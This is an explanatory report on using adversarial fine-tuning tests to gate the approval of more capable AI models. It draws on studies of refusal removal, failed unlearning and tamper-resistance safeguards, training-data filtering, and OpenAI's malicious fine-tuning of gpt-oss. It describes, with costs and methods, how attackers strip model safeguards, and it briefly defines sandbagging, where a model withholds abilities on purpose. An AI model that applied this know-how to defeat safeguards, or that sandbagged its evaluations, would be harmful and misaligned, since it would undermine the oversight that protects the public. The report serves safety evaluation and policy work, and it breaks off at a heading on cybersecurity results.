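# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a condition for approving more capable AI models

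## What would be tested, and what decision would depend on it?

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, testers retrain an AI model to be as capable as possible in a hazardous field, such as virology or computer intrusion, and then measure what it can do. The test imitates an attacker who has a copy of the model and knows how to modify it. OpenAI ran such tests in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model the public can download. Since then, researchers and legislators have drafted plans to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems and, in some cases, to restart it later under supervision. Restarting would require a way to decide when a more capable model may go ahead, and one option is to use the result of an adversarial fine-tuning test.

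### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. A developer sets the weights by training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. For gpt-oss-120b, this took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others offer closed-weight models, which customers use over the internet while the file stays on machines the developer controls.

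Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. It takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with good answers, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at tasks whose success can be checked, and the program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This requires a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones but no worked answers, so it can take a model beyond the examples people have written.

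Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The model's weights store this behavior like everything else it has learned, so more training can weaken it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can still hope to improve tamper resistance, which is how much retraining a safeguard withstands before it fails.

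Refusals also complicate measurement, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks a skill or that it has the skill but does not show it. Evaluators call a skill that the model has but does not show a withheld ability, and they call deliberate withholding sandbagging. Elicitation is their general term for bringing out what a model can do, whether through better prompts, tools such as web search, or fine-tuning.

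### A restart in steps

Plans for a halt mostly limit computing power, because AI chips are expensive and specialised enough for inspectors to track. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict by present standards, since training gpt-oss-120b took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much. Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but they leave the exact conditions for lifting it open to debate. Possible conditions include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent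 systems with human intentions work, and "strong misuse and proliferation controls".

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that how to end such an agreement has received little attention, and sketches a way to do it. The compute limit would rise gradually in steps, and before each step the parties would have to find that a "relaxation condition" holds. Such a condition creates a gate, a decision point where an authority reviews the evidence and approves or refuses a more capable model. Finke found little to copy from earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, because they mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave, and none specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

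The gate tests abilities, even though the limit counts operations, because operations are a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued unhindered through a five-year halt, a training run at the old limit would achieve what takes 3⁵, or 243, times as much computing today. Their draft restricts research partly for this reason, but some progress would probably still occur, and an authority that checked only the size of a run would miss it.

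A model could pass a test of hazardous skills and still be unsuitable for scaling up for other reasons. In the scheme Finke recommends, a new organisation would have five years to propose relaxation conditions, which must cover rogue AI and catastrophic social change as well as catastrophic misuse. Adversarial fine-tuning tests provide evidence mainly about misuse.

### Releasing, deploying and training

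The word "approval" covers three decisions in this debate, and a test that suits one of them may be of little use for another.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them to the public. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI cases from 2025. When outsiders found that an April update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and which Casper and colleagues count as having more than three million downloads a month. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off the developer's filters and retrain the model. The release decision therefore has to take account of every version that others might make.

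*Deploying a model behind a service* leaves the weights with the developer, who can check who the customers are, watch for misuse, block harmful outputs and withdraw the model. Most customers never change the weights, but some services sell fine-tuning, which researchers have used to bring out harmful behaviour. Deployment can therefore carry some of the same risks as releasing the weights.

*Permitting a larger training run* differs from both because the model does not yet exist. Testers can examine its predecessor, or checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, but they can examine the new model itself only after the run. By then the authority has already permitted the run and can decide only what the developer may do with the model.

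The 2025 tests informed only the release decision. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b and wanted to know whether attackers could raise its capability in biology, chemistry or cyber operations to the level the company calls "High". This is a question of absolute risk, which evaluators judge against a fixed level. OpenAI also asked about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what available models already pose. Marginal risk is relevant to a release decision because rival models may already be available to download. It is less useful for deciding whether to train a model more capable than any that exists, because there would be no comparable model to measure it against.

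### Whether any law or treaty contains such a gate

No treaty or law in force in late November 2026 appears to make approval depend on a test of this kind, though published drafts contain parts of such a rule. *Article IV*, a model treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require a state to report a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it begins, and to provide the training code and supervised access to the data. If the inspectors do not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, unless they have given notice that they need longer. They may ask for checkpoints, and if these show "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" they may stop the run until they deem it safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft by Scher and colleagues at that research institute includes an Article XIII that lets a technical body test new models to update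 the compute thresholds. Neither text ties a higher limit to a particular score or requires anyone to retrain a model before testing it.

Other plans are less specific on this point. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists a compute ceiling, chip monitoring, limits on research and international verification as the key elements of a halt. The forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out* presents a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would require rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold.

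In domestic law, an American bill comes closest to separating the decision to train a model from the decision to deploy it. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that developers would then need government authorisation to develop a qualifying model and approval before deploying it. The bill is still in committee. A narrower proposal, the American AI Security Act of November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review models before deployment but would not regulate who may train them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts it with President Trump's order of 2 June, which sets up voluntary access for government testers and expressly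 disclaims any licensing or preclearance.

There is even less between governments. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A shared testing method would be useful for any later approval condition, but nobody has yet proposed one in that forum.

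### Which version of the model the testers measure

An approval rule based on these tests would have to specify which versions of the model to test. The shipped model is the one users would receive, with its safety training intact. The refusal-stripped version, which laboratories often call "helpful-only", is a copy that testers have trained or edited to stop declining requests, without adding new skills. The fully retrained model has also lost its refusals, and testers have trained it in the hazardous field using whatever examples, practice tasks and tools they think will help. OpenAI calls its own work of this last kind malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

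The three versions of a model could score differently on a question about why a laboratory procedure with a dangerous virus keeps failing. The shipped model may refuse to answer and score zero, which shows that the refusal works but not whether the model could answer correctly. The refusal-stripped version will answer using what it learned in its original training, which may be little if the developer filtered out hazardous material, as OpenAI did with biosecurity text for gpt-oss. A fully retrained copy may also have learned what the filter removed, so its score reflects both the original training and what an attacker could add.

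The shipped model and its filters are the obvious things to test if the model will be deployed behind a service, but testing only these is plainly insufficient if the weights will be released. The version with refusals removed costs less to make than a fully retrained model and shows fairly well what the model already knows, but testing it will understate the danger wherever retraining adds real skill.

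### Threshold and margin

To make the logic of an approval rule clearer, let B be a budget for retraining, which includes computing power, data, skilled staff and time. Let W(B) be the highest score on a given test that any retraining within that budget could reach. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a retraining that uses none of the budget, so W(B) cannot fall as B grows.

Nobody can observe W(B), since that would mean trying every possible method. Testers try some methods and report the best score they get, S. Their methods are among those that W(B) takes into account, and therefore

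S ≤ W(B).

Measurement noise is the one exception. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model that gets half of them right on average will typically score about five points above or below 50. S can therefore exceed W(B) by luck, especially if testers train several copies and report the highest score.

S is thus a lower bound on the worst case, and this makes the results lopsided. Let T be the threshold, the level at which the authority refuses approval. If S reaches T, then W(B) does too, noise aside, and the authority has its answer. If S falls short of T, the worst case may lie on either side of it. A cautious authority allows for this with a margin m, and approves only if

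S + m < T.

The rule is safe when the margin m is at least as large as the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the score testers got from the model and the score a capable attacker could get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold T is 60, the testers' score S is 48 and m is 10. S plus m is 58, which is below the threshold, so the authority approves the model. If a better team could have reached 61, the gap was 13 and the approval was a mistake. A margin of 15 would have prevented it, but would also have led the authority to refuse some models whose true worst case was below 60.

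The gap has two sources. Testers may do worse than the best possible work within their own budget, a shortfall of W(B) − S, and the attacker may have a larger budget, B′, which adds W(B′) − W(B). m has to cover the sum, W(B′) − S. Finke describes an experiment, using prompts and no retraining, that shows how far a careful test can fall short. Testers with good incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and no single tester got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the system to public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

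If S comes from the current model but the approval is for a larger training run, the margin m must also cover the growth in ability between the two models, which nobody can measure in advance. Raising the limit in smaller steps keeps that part of the margin small and gives testers a new model to examine before each further increase.

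## What can fine-tuning bring back or add?

The margin an authority needs depends on how much an attacker can change a model and how much that costs. If a model has a hazardous skill but refuses to use it, a few dozen training examples can expose the skill. Knowledge that a developer suppressed or filtered out takes more work to restore, although the computing has cost less than $100 in published experiments on small models. Teaching a model a skill that no version of it ever had is probably much harder, because someone must first produce the training material, but researchers have published little on this.

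### Removing refusals

Training a model to refuse changes how it responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An attacker who wants answers about biology therefore only has to retrain the model to stop refusing, without teaching it any biology. A small set of examples in which the model complies can remove refusals across many subjects at once.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI measured the effect on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Llama models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, covering subjects as different as market manipulation and weapon design.

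They then measured accuracy and compliance separately. Accuracy came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also counted whichever answer letter the model rated most probable, which gave them a result even where the model would have refused. Compliance was the share of 283 openly harmful questions about biological weapons that the model agreed to answer, with an automated judge deciding which responses counted. They multiplied the two:

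effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the shipped model and a copy without its safeguards.

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The shipped models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful questions, while the altered copies complied with up to 95%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the largest model a score of about 0.04 at 5% compliance. If altered copies complied 90% of the time, the score would be about 0.77 for the largest model and 0.50 for the smallest. The gap between shipped and altered models widens with size because larger models know more, but refusals keep almost every shipped model's score near zero. In a staged restart, an authority that tested only shipped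 models could see nearly the same low score at every gate and approve each larger model in turn.

The measure is crude. A fully compliant model that guessed at random among four options would score 0.25. The researchers did not check whether the answers to the openly harmful questions were correct, and they accept that the measure overstates the danger if models do worse on those questions than on the harmless ones. It can also understate the danger. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), their shorter account of the work, the researchers warn that such small data sets may not bring out everything a model can do.

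Fine-tuning also made the models somewhat worse in general. An automated judge typically rated the retrained copies' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though the loss was smaller in larger models. Attackers can avoid most of this loss by editing the weights directly to remove refusals, which requires no training. Training-free methods can also defeat safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried such methods on two of these safeguards and raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% in most tests to between 16% and 96%. Once one person has published an altered copy of an open-weight model, others can use it without repeating the work.

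### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Besides training a model to refuse hazardous requests, a developer can try to make it ignorant of hazardous material. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model until it does badly on the unwanted subject, often by scrambling the internal signals that text on the subject produces. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. In filtering, the developer removes hazardous documents from the training text before the model learns from it.

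Unlearning and tamper-resistant training share a weakness because the model once learned the material. If traces of it remain in the weights, an attacker needs much less training to restore the knowledge than to teach it from scratch.

In 2024, developers made ambitious claims for these methods. Rosati and colleagues reported that a model with their safeguard, RepNoise, still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method meant mainly to keep knowledge useful for weapons out of a model. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.

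Both claims failed later that year under small changes to the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked the protected models that the developers had published. The original RepNoise software always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, repeated the attack five times and found that whether the safeguard held could depend on chance alone. TAR also failed under some random orders. Results also changed sharply when the team used a different program to run the same training, altered the training settings slightly, or changed the format of the test questions. Their attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number it was supposed to withstand.

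Qi and colleagues compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert attacking it with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks. A claim of tamper resistance should likewise specify the attacker's methods, amount of data and number of attempts. The group also found that a model's WMDP score can be unrelated to whether it has lost some kinds of weapons knowledge. An approval test that treated a low score as proof that the knowledge was gone would therefore be unreliable even before an attacker retrained the model.

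Researchers have since proposed many more safeguards, and the newer ones have not done much better. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025. Some are designed to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. Others are designed to ruin the model's general ability if anyone tries to teach it such behaviour, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The researchers applied six of these safeguards to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each run went through the examples three times, in 3,375 steps, and the researchers repeated it at three intensities.

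In all 72 runs against protected models, the model was more harmful after the attack than before. An automated judge rated how useful its answers to harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rise was 0.37. The safeguards made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest attack intensity, where the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and an unprotected model reached 0.528. These experiments mostly test willingness to help rather than hidden knowledge, so they are stronger evidence about refusals than about unlearning. Each run also used only one random order.

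### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can't revive knowledge of documents a model never saw, so filtering training data has lasted longer under fine-tuning than anything developers do to a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents that contained terms from a list of words associated with hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

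The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text of the kind the filter had removed. The attack used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Filtering was the most resistant method in all but one of O'Brien and colleagues' comparisons. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not affect it, but quickly disabled the best of the older methods, circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal signals that hazardous text produces.

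Filtering could not stop models from using outside knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the models used it well. Circuit breaking blocked this, which suggested combining the two methods, but none of the defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, since a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. Still, testers who fine-tune a model but give it no search tool may miss much of what an attacker would get.

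When the results appeared, Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The attempts were modest, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours of H200 time, or $50. They treat the 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted that many. Either way, an experiment that stops at $50 cannot show that filtering would hold against an attacker with a much larger budget. The price also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 24,000 documents that other researchers had already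 collected.

Filters also let some knowledge through. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, which is a useful reduction, but the models still scored well above random guessing.

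### Protein and genome models

Specialised biological models are a harder test of filtering. They are much smaller than chatbots, their developers usually publish the weights, and filtering is their main safeguard. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. It can then estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect what a protein does. This is useful for vaccine research but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

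Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, trained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size they trained one model on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. This let them define recovery exactly, as the point at which a filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Filtering did more damage in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Results on other proteins hardly changed. The loss was uneven across viral families, and the researchers could be confident of a decline on this task only for retroviruses.

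Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored the average performance at every size. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and under the study's assumptions it costs about $3.30 on rented chips.

| Parameters | Computing needed to restore sequence prediction | Computing needed to restore mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 exaFLOP (about $0.15) | under 0.15 exaFLOP (about $0.50) |
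| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP (about $1–1.50) | under 0.15 exaFLOP (about $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP (about $14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOP (about $2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOP (about $16–24) |

The longest of these runs used about 1.3 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number used in the models' original training. Even the upper figure of 24 exaFLOP is about 1/400 of the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. A limit on computing power can slow the creation of new models, but inspectors enforcing it would not notice someone retraining an existing model.

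Costs rise with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think they could become an obstacle for much larger models. Costs would have to rise very steeply to do so, since even a thousandfold increase would bring the bill to less than $80,000, which a company or a government could easily pay. The figures also leave out the work of finding and preparing the sequences. That hardly matters for viral proteins, because most of the data are public, but it may matter a great deal in other fields. The study measures how well models predict viral proteins, and nobody has yet translated that skill into a probability of harm.

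The evidence on genome models, which learn from DNA, is thinner. The developers of Evo 2, a prominent open-weight model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a 2025 study by Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. But nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

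Scale AI, which developed the BioRiskEval test framework with Princeton University and other partners, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models, where common techniques can recover it. Wei, Siegel and Henderson present the same work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* and name Evo 2 as the kind of model at risk. The protein study's results mostly suggest otherwise. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models apparently needed data on a family itself, not just its relatives, to do well on it.

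This disagreement affects how much governments can achieve by restricting access to the most dangerous data as well as to the weights. Restricting the data will achieve more if an attacker must teach the model the missing material than if the model still has part of that knowledge. The protein results also provide some evidence that part of the knowledge remains. When the researchers fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model.

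### Adding skill the model never had

To restore filtered knowledge, an attacker has to find existing documents or sequences. But some skills aren't written down anywhere in a usable form. For example, virologists learn at the bench to tell why a culture failed, and a model cannot learn this from published papers that describe only the successful attempts. To teach it, someone would have to persuade experts to write out worked solutions, or else build practice tasks that let the model learn by trial and error.

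Reinforcement learning can add new skills more easily in some fields than in others, because it requires an automatic way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Checking is fairly easy in computer intrusion, where a program can test thousands of times a day whether the model has broken into a practice machine. In biology, the final check is often a laboratory experiment that takes days or weeks. For the same amount of computing, retraining is therefore likely to add more new skill in cyber operations than in laboratory work, so a single computing budget for both fields would test them unequally.

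The protein study gives a small example of added skill. Fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins also helped the unfiltered model, which had no lost skill to recover. The correlation between its predictions and measured effects in viral proteins rose from about 0.26 to about 0.31, calculated from the gaps that Maiwald and colleagues report. The improvement depended on a public collection of results from 217 sets of experiments. Producing those measurements would have cost far more than the computing.

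Likewise, in a serious attempt to teach a language model weapons-related skills, the cost of chips matters less than the attacker's access to experts, private data and suitable practice tasks. This makes it difficult for testers to match their adversary, since a state weapons programme might hold records that no testing team could obtain. Testers also have reason to be careful with what they produce, because a good training set for hazardous biology would be dangerous if it leaked. For this reason, Dombrowski and colleagues chose not to publish even the answers to their harmful test questions.

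It is also unclear when such a test is finished. Removing a model's refusals can reveal at most what it already knew, and a model trained on filtered data can be compared, at least in research, with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. There is no such reference point when fine-tuning teaches a model something new. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this more demanding kind, in which OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. The test could establish only what one well-equipped team managed to add.

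Rising scores can mislead as well. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce their filter by training models on deliberately false biology text written by another AI system. They expected scores on hazardous questions to fall, but the scores often rose. Since false text cannot teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the questions. The WMDP biology test does contain such patterns, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% by chance. An authority that based its threshold on such questions could refuse a model whose real skill had not changed.

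### Why a short retraining test can make a safeguard look strong

The developer of an open-weight model must choose a safeguard before release, while the attacker can study the released model and then decide how long to train it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this order explains why so many safeguards fail. Each of the fifteen they surveyed is designed around a limited kind of attack, such as a small change in the weights or a short simulated attack. As the attacker continues training, the model changes more than the developer prepared for.

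A safeguard of this sort keeps the worst-case score W(B) flat for small budgets but lets it rise for larger ones. Suppose the score stays at 30 for the first 500 steps and then rises to 55 by step 3,000. With a threshold of 50 and a margin of 15, an authority that stopped testing at 500 steps would approve the model, since 30 plus 15 is less than 50, but an attacker who trained it for one more afternoon would push it above the threshold.

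Some of the safeguards that Zloczower and colleagues tested did not even delay the attack much. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of the three passes through the data, at about the same point as in the unprotected model. They advise measuring harmfulness repeatedly during the attack and running the same attack on an unprotected model for comparison. They also cite a rule of thumb from older work by Carlini and colleagues on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems. The rule is to double the length of the attack and see whether it gets any further, because few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

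Testers also have to track general ability, because an attack can make a model less capable as well as more harmful. An attack on Alibaba's Qwen3 partly overcame a safeguard called VAA, and harmfulness reached 0.36, but the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46% to 26%, about what guessing would produce on a typical four-option test. A tester who looked only at harmfulness would have overstated the danger. With a different safeguard on Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 0.01 to 0.39 while general accuracy improved.

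A curve that stays flat is the hardest result to interpret. The safeguard VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the model Zephyr through all 3,375 steps and at every intensity, the only clear success among the 24 combinations of safeguard and model. It also reduced the share of ordinary questions Zephyr answered correctly before the attack from 66% to 43%. Zloczower and colleagues do not claim that the protection would last through a longer attack or one with different data. When approval depends on such a test, a flat curve is evidence only about the methods the testers used. If they were trying to add new skill, the curve may also have levelled off because they ran out of good training material, in which case an attacker with better material would have got further.

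## What did OpenAI do to gpt-oss before releasing it, and what did it find?

OpenAI retrained one copy of gpt-oss-120b for biology and another for cybersecurity, and published the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* when it released the model in August 2025. The retraining raised the biology scores substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web, but it hardly changed the cybersecurity scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that neither retrained copy had reached the High capability level.

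### The assumed attacker

The worst case depends on the attacker, and OpenAI's researchers assumed one who understands machine learning and can run reinforcement learning at scale, collect training material in a hazardous field, and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can train gpt-oss much further once OpenAI has released it. This description sets the retraining budget B in the approval rule.

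Expertise seems to limit this attacker more than money does. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. That total excludes the failed runs, experienced staff and trillions of tokens of prepared text that a first attempt would need.

OpenAI simulated an attacker with better methods than most real attackers would have. Its researchers used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and they ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. They still did not expect dramatic changes in general ability, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning. They were looking for improvements in particular hazardous skills.

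OpenAI's threat model also left out attackers who build on someone else's retraining. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. Anyone could then build on that work without paying for it.

OpenAI did no special retraining for a third category of severe risk it tracks, the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research. The researchers judged gpt-oss to be far from High in this category and thought further fine-tuning would add little, since the model had already been trained on many software engineering and research tasks. OpenAI's closed-weight models o3 and o4-mini scored highest on the tests it ran for this ability.

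### Training for biology

OpenAI's researchers first ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. The model largely kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unlike the copies that Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned.

They then trained a copy to do as well as possible in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that earlier work at OpenAI had found large gains in biology from browsing. The researchers therefore trained gpt-oss, which could already use a web browser, to search and read more effectively while it reasoned. The training material included public biology questions, including the WMDP questions that other studies use as a test. It also included private sets, one of which OpenAI had built with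 Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work.

In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most in debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. To improve this, the researchers had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. Assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have, which OpenAI considers a reason to treat the result as an upper bound on what novices could gain. Some of the training material also resembled the tests, so the scores may have risen more than the model's skill did, which would make an approval decision based on them more cautious.

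### Results in biology

OpenAI classifies a model as High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Testing this directly would require something close to a weapons project, so the researchers used written questions as proxies. They had scores from scientists with doctorates for most of these. The table combines the paper's results with the human scores from the model card.

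| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual (80th percentile); 80% for the experts' most common answers | above the individual, below the group | one point above |
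| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher baseline | below both | below |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below |

On the long-form questions, the shipped model scored zero because it refused all of them, while the retrained copy beat the expert baseline. An automated judge marked the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked the judge's marks against a biosecurity expert's. The other three tests contain mostly harmless questions about laboratory work, so the shipped model rarely refused them and there were fewer refusals for retraining to remove.

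Protocol debugging was the skill where the model still fell short. Each of the 108 ProtocolQA questions describes a common published procedure containing a serious error, gives the failed result and asks how to fix it. Nineteen scientists provided the human scores, and every model OpenAI compared scored below their median.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study, partly because answers to published protocols may be available online. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the lab, then described what happens when a particular step is done badly, such as preparing a tissue sample the wrong way. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each. OpenAI's indicative threshold is based on the scores of only twelve experts, who answered one question per procedure. Every model also scored below this threshold.

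Human baselines are easy to misread because they depend on the version of the test. The model card includes an older set of 350 virology questions, on which humans scored 40% on average. For the paper, OpenAI's researchers used an updated version of the same test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, and reported an average expert score of 22%. An authority that defined its threshold as "the level of an average expert" would have to specify which version it meant.

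SecureBio also ran four of its own automated tests on the retrained copy, covering work with particular human pathogens, basic molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. Averaged over the four, retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. Because gpt-oss cannot read images, the virology test used only the 101 questions that don't need one. The specialist test had 70 questions. With so few questions, a difference of a few points on either test could be chance.

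SecureBio's wider assessment was less favourable to gpt-oss. It included long design tasks, multi-step exercises with tools, and manual attempts by specialists to obtain harmful help. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio found gpt-oss better than DeepSeek's model in general, but below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Two models with similar scores on short questions can therefore differ in how useful they are for a longer project, and an authority that relied on those scores alone would miss the difference.

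Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out during the study, after SecureBio had finished, and OpenAI tested them itself. The retrained gpt-oss was the strongest open-weight model overall but seldom led by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, and its lead on the long-form questions was within the noise. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss without the retraining also clearly beat the other open-weight models. On marginal risk, OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available to the public.

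### Results in cybersecurity

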